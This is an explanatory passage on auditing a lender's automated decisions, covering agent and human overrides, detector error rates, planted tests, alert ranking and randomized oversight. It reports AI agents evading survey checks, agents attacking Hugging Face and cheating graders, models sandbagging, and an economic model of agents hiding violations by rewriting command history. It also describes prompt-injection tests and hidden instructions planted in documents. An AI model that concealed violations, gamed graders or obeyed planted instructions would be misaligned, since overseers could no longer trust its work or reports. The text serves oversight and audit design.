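An agent can also imitate these signals. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered online surveys with plausible reading times, pointer movements, and typing that included mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. These checks test only the answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent would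 evade detectors that analyze movement. It does show that a survey company can no longer treat a correct answer as evidence that a person responded.

When agents are rare, even a good detector that catches 90% of the overrides made by agents and wrongly flags 2% of those made by people can flag more human overrides than agent ones.

| Of the day's 140 overrides, made by an agent | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are false |
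| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 76% |

Suppose an update makes the agent pause more naturally, and the detector now catches only 40% of its overrides. With ten agent overrides a day, the expected number of alarms falls from 11.6 to 6.6. A manager could easily mistake this for a drop in agent use. The lender should therefore run known agents through the detector after every update, including agents the detector wasn't trained on.

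### People inside services sold as automated

A supplier can also use people to do work that the lender believes is automated. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. Nate claimed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. The prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

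The lender could have this problem with the outside service that reads its payslips. A worker there could type in €2,600, and the lender's log could wrongly attribute the figure to text-recognition software. The worker may be more accurate than the software, but the lender would unknowingly be sending private documents to people, and nobody could re-run the reading.

An auditor can send many documents at once and time the results. If five people need two minutes for each payslip, 100 payslips will take them 40 minutes. Software running on enough servers may finish in seconds. The auditor can repeat the test at night and on the suppliers' public holidays, when a human team would probably be slower. Slow results don't prove that people did the work, because a supplier can limit the speed of its software. A fast average doesn't rule out people either, since the service may send them only the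 payslips that its software can't read.

The lender will usually learn more by requiring the supplier to label each result as automatic or manual, and by inspecting the supplier's staffing and work records. These labels need an outside check, as do the manual-order labels on exchanges.

### AI inside steps assigned to people

An AI's decision is also sometimes logged as a person's. The lender's rules require a second underwriter to confirm large overrides, but she could paste the case into a chatbot and copy its answer. The log would then name two people, though only one of them had judged the case.

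*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in researchers' reviews of each other's papers for several AI conferences. The method estimates the share across all the reviews together and does not classify individual ones.

A single word shows the principle. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of reviews by people and 11% of reviews by a language model. If a share α of the reviews comes from the model, the word should appear in

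1% + α × 10%

of them. If it appears in 2%, α is 0.1, so the model wrote about a tenth of the reviews. The researchers combined many words. The estimate depends on people's vocabulary staying the same, and it can't identify who used a model.

Pangram, a company that sells a text detector, reported a higher figure in late 2025. It classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, as fully AI-generated. The earlier figure is a share of text and Pangram's is a share of whole reviews, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. Pangram's figure also depends on the accuracy of its detector.

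Using detectors that judge individual texts can lead to false accusations. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign learners. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. Newer detectors may do much better, but the lender would have to test them on its own staff's writing.

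The lender's override reasons are especially hard for an AI-text detector to classify because they are short and formulaic whoever writes them, as in "Payslip shows a second job missing from the income field." Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 1.4 of 140 human-written reasons a day, or 350 in a year of 250 working days.

The wording may also be weak evidence of who made the decision. A detector could flag an underwriter who reviewed the case carefully and used a chatbot only to correct her grammar, but miss one who copied the chatbot's decision and explained it in his own words.

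A planted test case gives more direct evidence. The auditor can add hidden text to a dummy payslip, instructing any language model that reads it to include an unusual phrase in its reply. If the phrase turns up in the underwriter's explanation, she almost certainly gave the document to a model. If it doesn't, she may have typed the details into the chatbot, or the model may not have followed the instruction. The lender should tell staff that it runs such tests, and use only invented applicants.

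### How much the evidence lets an auditor say

The auditor should match the wording of her report to the strongest evidence she has. The evidence gets stronger down the table.

| Evidence | What the auditor can write |
| --- | --- |
| An account name | "Somebody or something used underwriter 27's account." |
| The name and unusual behaviour | "The timing is unusual for underwriter 27 and resembles software." |
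| A session record that the suspect couldn't alter | "The override came from a session on the agent's server." |
| A verified token naming both parties | "Somebody or something used the agent's credential, with underwriter 27's authority." |
| A matching agent run and system-level record | "The review agent sent the override during run 812." |
| The same match, with other explanations tested and ruled out | "The review agent made the override, and we found no sign that anyone else directed it." |

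Agreement between the records in the lower rows adds little evidence if one engineer can edit all of them. For the last row, the auditor also needs to check the agent's memory and instructions, because an administrator can plant a note there that causes the agent itself to send an override.

Some evidence clears one person without identifying another. Suppose the booking system lists clerk 12 as paying out the loan to the applicant who scored 598, but staff records show that she was on leave and her laptop was switched off all day. The auditor can report that somebody or something else probably used clerk 12's account, but still needs the session record to identify who or what it was.

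## Choosing what to investigate and estimating what was missed

Finding out who used clerk 12's account could take an auditor most of a day. She can't spend that long on every alert, and most alerts from a statistical detector are false.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 14 of the day's 10,000 applications involve an unlogged intervention, the same as the number of loans with no logged approval. Also suppose a detector catches 90% of the interventions and wrongly flags 1% of the other applications.

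| | Applications | Alerts expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an unlogged intervention | 14 | 12.6 |
| Without one | 9,986 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 112.5 |

Only 11% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, a day's alerts take 28 hours, or a day's work for about four people.

Catching every intervention would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 12%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 56%. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model of a regulator that uses AI to monitor firms. In the model, when the people reviewing flags have little time, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and a partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring anyone.

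Exact comparisons do much better than statistical detectors. When the auditor matched bookings with approvals, 14 of the 19 unmatched bookings were real discrepancies. She should therefore run the exact comparisons first and use statistical detectors for interventions that leave no mismatch, such as inflated incomes.

### Combining detectors

A second detector can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it also catches 90% of interventions and wrongly flags 1% of other applications.

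| Applications the auditor checks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by one particular detector | 12.6 | 99.9 | 11% |
| Flagged by either detector | 13.9 | 198.7 | 7% |
| Flagged by both detectors | 11.3 | 1.0 | 92% |

If two detectors make mistakes independently, an auditor who checks only the applications that both flag misses about one more real intervention a day but avoids about 99 false alarms. Detectors often make the same mistakes, however. If both react to unusually large loans, the second might also flag half of the first one's false alarms. About 50 false alarms would then remain, and only 19% of the alerts would be real interventions.

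An auditor can also save money by running a cheap check on every case and an expensive one only on the cases the first check flags. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this on two simulated systems of AI agents, with ten attacks and ten ordinary runs in each. A cheap check followed by a language-model audit caught every attack without a false alarm. Compared with a full audit of every run, this approach used 82% fewer tokens in one system and 86% fewer in the other.

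The method performed worse on a broader set of cases. One criterion, based on accumulated suspicion, added eight detections and one false alarm on the test cases, but two detections and five false alarms on the validation cases. Without that criterion, the method would have caught 63% of the test attacks and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary runs. At the lender's 500 agent reviews a day, that false-alarm rate would produce about 22 false alarms daily.

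### Ranking alerts by consequence

If the auditor has time for only 20 of the 112 alerts, a random 20 will contain about two real interventions. She can instead multiply the chance that each alert is real by the amount at stake and start with the largest result.

| Alert | Chance that it is real | Amount at stake | Chance × amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual override on a small loan | 60% | €1,000 | €600 |
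| Unusual override on a large loan | 10% | €30,000 | €3,000 |
| Cut-off possibly lowered for an afternoon | 5% | €650,000 (65 loans of €10,000) | €32,500 |

The cut-off alert ranks first even though it is probably false. These amounts overstate the likely loss, since most borrowers repay. They also exclude harm to wrongly declined applicants, because the lender loses little when it refuses a good customer. The auditor should therefore rank declined applications separately.

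If she always follows the ranking, staff may learn that nobody checks small loans. She can make this less likely by also choosing some cases at random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same mix of targeted and random checks for AI agents, which might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect an audit.

### Setting a threshold in a pension register

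In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used real records to test a way to control the number of alerts. They worked with SPV, the Swedish agency that administers government employees' pensions. Employers must tell SPV when somebody's job ends, but some forget, and others report that a job has ended when the person still works there.

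The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 possible facts about each. SPV's internal audit expert labelled 6,538 records (5%) as errors because somebody had later added or removed the end date of a job. The researchers used XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. They trained it on nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every record.

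The program gives each record a probability of being an error, and the auditor checks the records above a threshold she chooses. The researchers tried nine thresholds, including these five. The number of records flagged at each of the four lower thresholds is calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Threshold | Records flagged | Share of flagged records that were errors | Share of all labelled errors flagged |
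| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | About 18,000 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.2 | About 9,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 0.3 | About 3,600 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.4 | About 2,300 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1,612 | 73% | 18% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program flagged 1,612 records, of which 1,177 were errors and 435 were correct. A random selection of the same size would contain only about 80 errors, so the ranking was very useful, but the program still missed 82% of the labelled errors. One passage in the study says the program identified 73% of errors, but 73% is the share of flagged records that were errors.

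The best threshold depends on how much a check costs and how much finding an error saves. If a check costs €20 and finding an error saves €400, the auditor should check any record with more than a 5% chance of being wrong (20 / 400). Svanberg and colleagues had no such figures for SPV, so they left the choice of threshold to its auditors. They also used the SHAP method to calculate how much each fact raised or lowered a record's probability of being wrong. For example, it showed that records from one employer were more likely to be wrong, which an auditor could discuss with that employer.

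The labels cover only errors that somebody had already found and corrected, so some of the 435 false alarms may be real errors that nobody had noticed. The program may also be poor at finding errors unlike the corrected ones.

The lender couldn't apply this method directly to all its applications. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against using the method when the rate is below 0.5%. The lender's rate is 0.14%, and even if the auditor found all 14 interventions every day, she would need 72 days to collect 1,000 examples. The method might work on a narrower group, such as applicants who score just above the cut-off. In the earlier example, officers had raised the scores of about 49 of the 248 applicants in that group, or 20%. But a model trained on that group would learn to find only that kind of intervention.

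Svanberg and colleagues discuss a study by Rozario and Issa of duplicate payments in a US county, where the error rate was closer to the lender's. Only 7 of 6,980 flagged payments were real errors. Weighted rules written with the help of experts reduced the list to 800 payments, which included four of the seven errors, but 199 of every 200 payments on the shorter list were still false alarms.

### Investigating an alert

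Once the auditor has chosen an alert, the order of her work matters. For the 14 loans without a logged approval, she could take these steps:

1. **Preserve short-lived evidence.** She copies the records with the shortest retention before she interviews anyone, since her questions could warn the person responsible. If a machine's memory may hold evidence, she copies it before anybody restarts the machine. She hashes each copy so that she can later prove nobody changed it.
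2. **Rule out timing and version errors.** She checks for decisions made near midnight, clocks in different time zones, and servers running an old model.
3. **Seek the authorisation.** A repair ticket covers nine of the 14 loans. She checks that somebody with the authority to approve the repair did so before the payouts, and that the ticket lists those nine applications. A general instruction to "fix stuck loans" wouldn't authorise paying an applicant whom the model had declined. Nobody can find an authorisation for the other five loans, including the one to the applicant who scored 598.
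4. **Identify the actor.** She uses session and system-level records, and claims no more than they support.
5. **Measure the effect on cases.** She looks for other cases that the same person or program changed by the same route. If a script paid out the five loans, she examines everything it did since it was installed. For each case, she works out what the lender would have decided without the intervention.
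6. **Repair the decision and the logging path.** The lender adds a correction to the log and keeps the original entry. It may be unable to cancel a loan that it has already paid out, but it can reconsider an applicant whom somebody wrongly declined. It also changes the payout screen so that every manual payment leaves an entry, then makes a test payment to check.

The nine authorised repairs are still unlogged interventions, so they need step 6 too. If the lender corrects the five unauthorised loans but leaves the payout screen as it is, the next manual payment will also go unlogged.

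The lender may have to act before the investigation ends. For systems of AI agents, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests responses that become stricter as confidence grows, from closer scrutiny to restricted communication and then sanctions. At the lender, a weak alert might lead only to more checks. A stronger one might justify holding payments made by the same route, and convincing evidence might justify suspending a login.

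AI can help read the records, but the auditor should check its important findings against the originals. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine after the attack on Hugging Face and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. The investigators warned that the AI might have made errors they hadn't caught, and that one model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

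### Planted test interventions

An auditor who investigates only alerts learns nothing about the interventions that raised no alert. To estimate how many she misses, she can make some harmless interventions herself and count how many her methods find.

Suppose she plants 50 in dummy applications over a month and her methods find 40, a detection rate of 80%. If the same methods find 12 real interventions, the estimated total is

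12 / 0.8 = 15

so she has probably missed about three. With only 50 tests, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which would put the total between about 13 and 18.

The estimate also depends on planting the right kinds of intervention.

| Planted intervention | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision changed in the database | 25 | 24 | 96% |
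| Income raised before scoring | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 80% |

If all 12 real interventions involved raising an income, the auditor should divide by 0.64 instead, which gives about 19. It is therefore better to estimate each kind of intervention separately.

The people who review alerts shouldn't know which cases are tests, because they may examine those cases more carefully. Someone outside the team should hold a sealed list of the tests, because otherwise the auditor's own changes would be unlogged interventions. The lender also has to block payouts on the dummy applications and remove these applications from its reports.

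Planted cases may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the cases in which an agent cheated on its task, and about 80% of those in which it hid its abilities. Researchers had planted many of the hidden-ability cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task, then removing the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, so a lender should count refusals separately from clean results.

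Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable when an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. If an auditor knows the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, she can estimate the share of cases with an intervention, π, from the share that her detector flags, q:

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the lender's detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it flags 40 of the day's 500 agent reviews, or 8%. Then π is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, which is 20 reviews. This total is useful to the auditor even though she would expect only 16 of the 40 flags to be real.

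The formula is unreliable when interventions are rare. The detector in the first example flags about 112 of 10,000 applications, which implies 14 interventions if its false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. If the rate is 1.1%, the same number of flags implies only about three.

### A random sample with nothing in it

The auditor can also check a random sample thoroughly, whether or not a detector flagged the cases. Suppose she examines 300 of the day's applications and finds no unlogged interventions. If a share p of all applications had one, the chance of finding none would be about

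(1 − p)^300

If the intervention rate is about 1%, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 5% chance of containing no interventions. A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, or 100 interventions a day among 10,000 decisions. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit.

If there were 14 interventions that day, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about two times in three. The EDPS checklist suggests a 10% sample, which here is 1,000 applications. If the auditor found no interventions in that sample, there could still have been up to about 28 that day. The auditor would have to examine about 1,930 applications to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 14.

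Pooling several days is more practical. If the auditor checks 300 applications a day for 30 days and finds nothing, the limit falls to 3 / 9,000, or about three interventions a day on average. But this result doesn't rule out a single day with many more interventions, because she checked only 3% of each day's applications.

The limit covers only interventions that her check can detect. If she compares incomes with payslips, she won't find interventions in which staff confirmed an income by phone. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, found this problem in the US tax authority's random audits. The audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income, so they underestimated evasion by the people with the highest incomes. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this, because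 the additional audits would have missed the same kinds of evasion.

The auditor can partly correct for this by planting test interventions in the sample. If her check finds only 60% of them, she should divide the limit of 100 by 0.6, which gives about 167. She can't correct for kinds of intervention she didn't think to plant.

### Two methods that find some of the same cases

An auditor can use two detection methods to estimate the total number of unlogged interventions. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

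Suppose that in one week, comparing records finds 60 unlogged interventions and a separate review of timing finds 40. Both methods find 24 of the same cases. The timing review therefore found 24 of the 60 cases that the comparison had found, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all interventions, its 40 cases imply a total of

60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two methods together found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different cases, so about 24 remain unknown. This estimate has a standard error of about 9 from chance alone.

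The calculation assumes that cases found by one method are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. In practice, some interventions are easier for every method to find. Suppose there are actually 150 interventions, 100 careless and 50 careful. The comparison finds 60% of the careless ones, the timing review independently finds 40% of them, and neither finds any of the careful ones. The auditor again gets 60 cases from the comparison and 40 from the timing review, with 24 found by both, and estimates a total of 100. That estimate implies she missed 24 cases, but she missed 74.

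Two AI auditors may also share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that checks purchase orders and invoices, and a supplier's note with a hidden instruction to ignore a problem. It argues that two auditors with different vendors and tools should react to the instruction nearly independently. The paper reasons from the design and does not test this claim, and models from different vendors could still make similar mistakes.

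The estimate can also be too high if the two methods find different kinds of intervention. If one finds mainly database changes and the other mainly raised incomes, few cases will appear on both lists, and dividing by a small overlap gives a large total. Poor matching also shrinks the overlap. If the auditor fails to recognise four of the 24 shared cases, her estimate rises from 100 to 120. She should remove false alarms before comparing the lists and estimate each kind of intervention separately. She should also keep each team from seeing the other's results, because one team might copy cases from the other, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

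### How audits can change what people and agents hide

A past detection rate can become wrong when the lender audits more often, because people and agents may conceal more. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines this in an economic model. An AI provider commits to auditing at random with a certain probability, which the agent knows, and sets the sanction for a violation. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it chooses the unauthorised one, how much to conceal. For example, it might rewrite its command history or use a part of the system with weaker logging.

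Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 20 points when an audit catches it in a violation and 2 points whenever it conceals one. Audits catch 90% of open violations but only 30% of concealed ones.

| | 10% of cases audited | 25% of cases audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 | 0.25 × 0.9 × 20 = 4.5 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 2 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.6 | 2 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.5 |
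| Agent that would gain 3 points | Violates openly | Obeys |
| Agent that would gain 5 points | Violates openly | Violates and conceals it |
| Chance of catching a violation | 9% | 7.5% |

More auditing deters the agent that would gain 3 points from a violation, but the agent that would gain 5 still commits the violation and now conceals it. If 100 agents would each gain 5 points, all 100 violate the rules at either audit rate, but the expected number of detections falls from 9 to 7.5. An auditor who saw only the detections might think that behaviour had improved.

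The audit rate needed to deter an agent depends on its gain g, the cost of concealment c, the chance d that an audit catches the concealed violation, and the sanction S:

audit rate = (g − c) / (d × S)

For an agent that would gain 5 points from a violation and would conceal it, this is 3 / (0.3 × 20), or 50%. Raising the sanction from 20 to 200 points lowers it to 5%. But if the agent can erase all the evidence for 2 points, d is zero, and no audit rate or sanction is enough.

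Gans and Holden therefore find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must have no way to find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to make the sanction large enough. If the agent can find out, it can limit its violations to cases that won't be audited. In the example, if the agent could find out by giving up 1 point, the provider would have to audit at least 80% of cases, however large the sanction.

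The provider can also reduce what the agent gains from a violation. An agent may face a task that has no permitted solution and earn nothing for stopping. If an unauthorised attempt takes no effort and the only penalty is losing the reward, the agent does at least as well by making the attempt as by stopping. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. At the lender, that could mean giving the review agent a good score when it passes a case to an underwriter because it can't verify a payslip.

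Gans and Holden apply the model to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents expected disqualification at worst, so they had little to lose by cheating on tasks they couldn't solve legitimately. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to study it. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden therefore attribute the failure to the size of the sanction and the timing of the audit draw, both of which the provider had chosen.

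This explanation fits one incident, but the working paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't test the model in an experiment. The model assumes that the agent understands the chance of an audit and weighs it against the sanction. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a sanction written into an agent's training objective may not change which action it prefers. The mechanism can apply to people too, but an employer can't increase a clerk's punishment without limit.

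The lender can still guard against the behaviour the model predicts by choosing which agent reviews to audit only after they are finished, and by keeping the evidence where the agent can't change it. Whenever it changes the audit rate, it should repeat its planted tests and include some concealed interventions. In the example, an auditor who kept using the old detection rate of 9% would estimate about 83 violations from 7.5 detections, when there were still 100.
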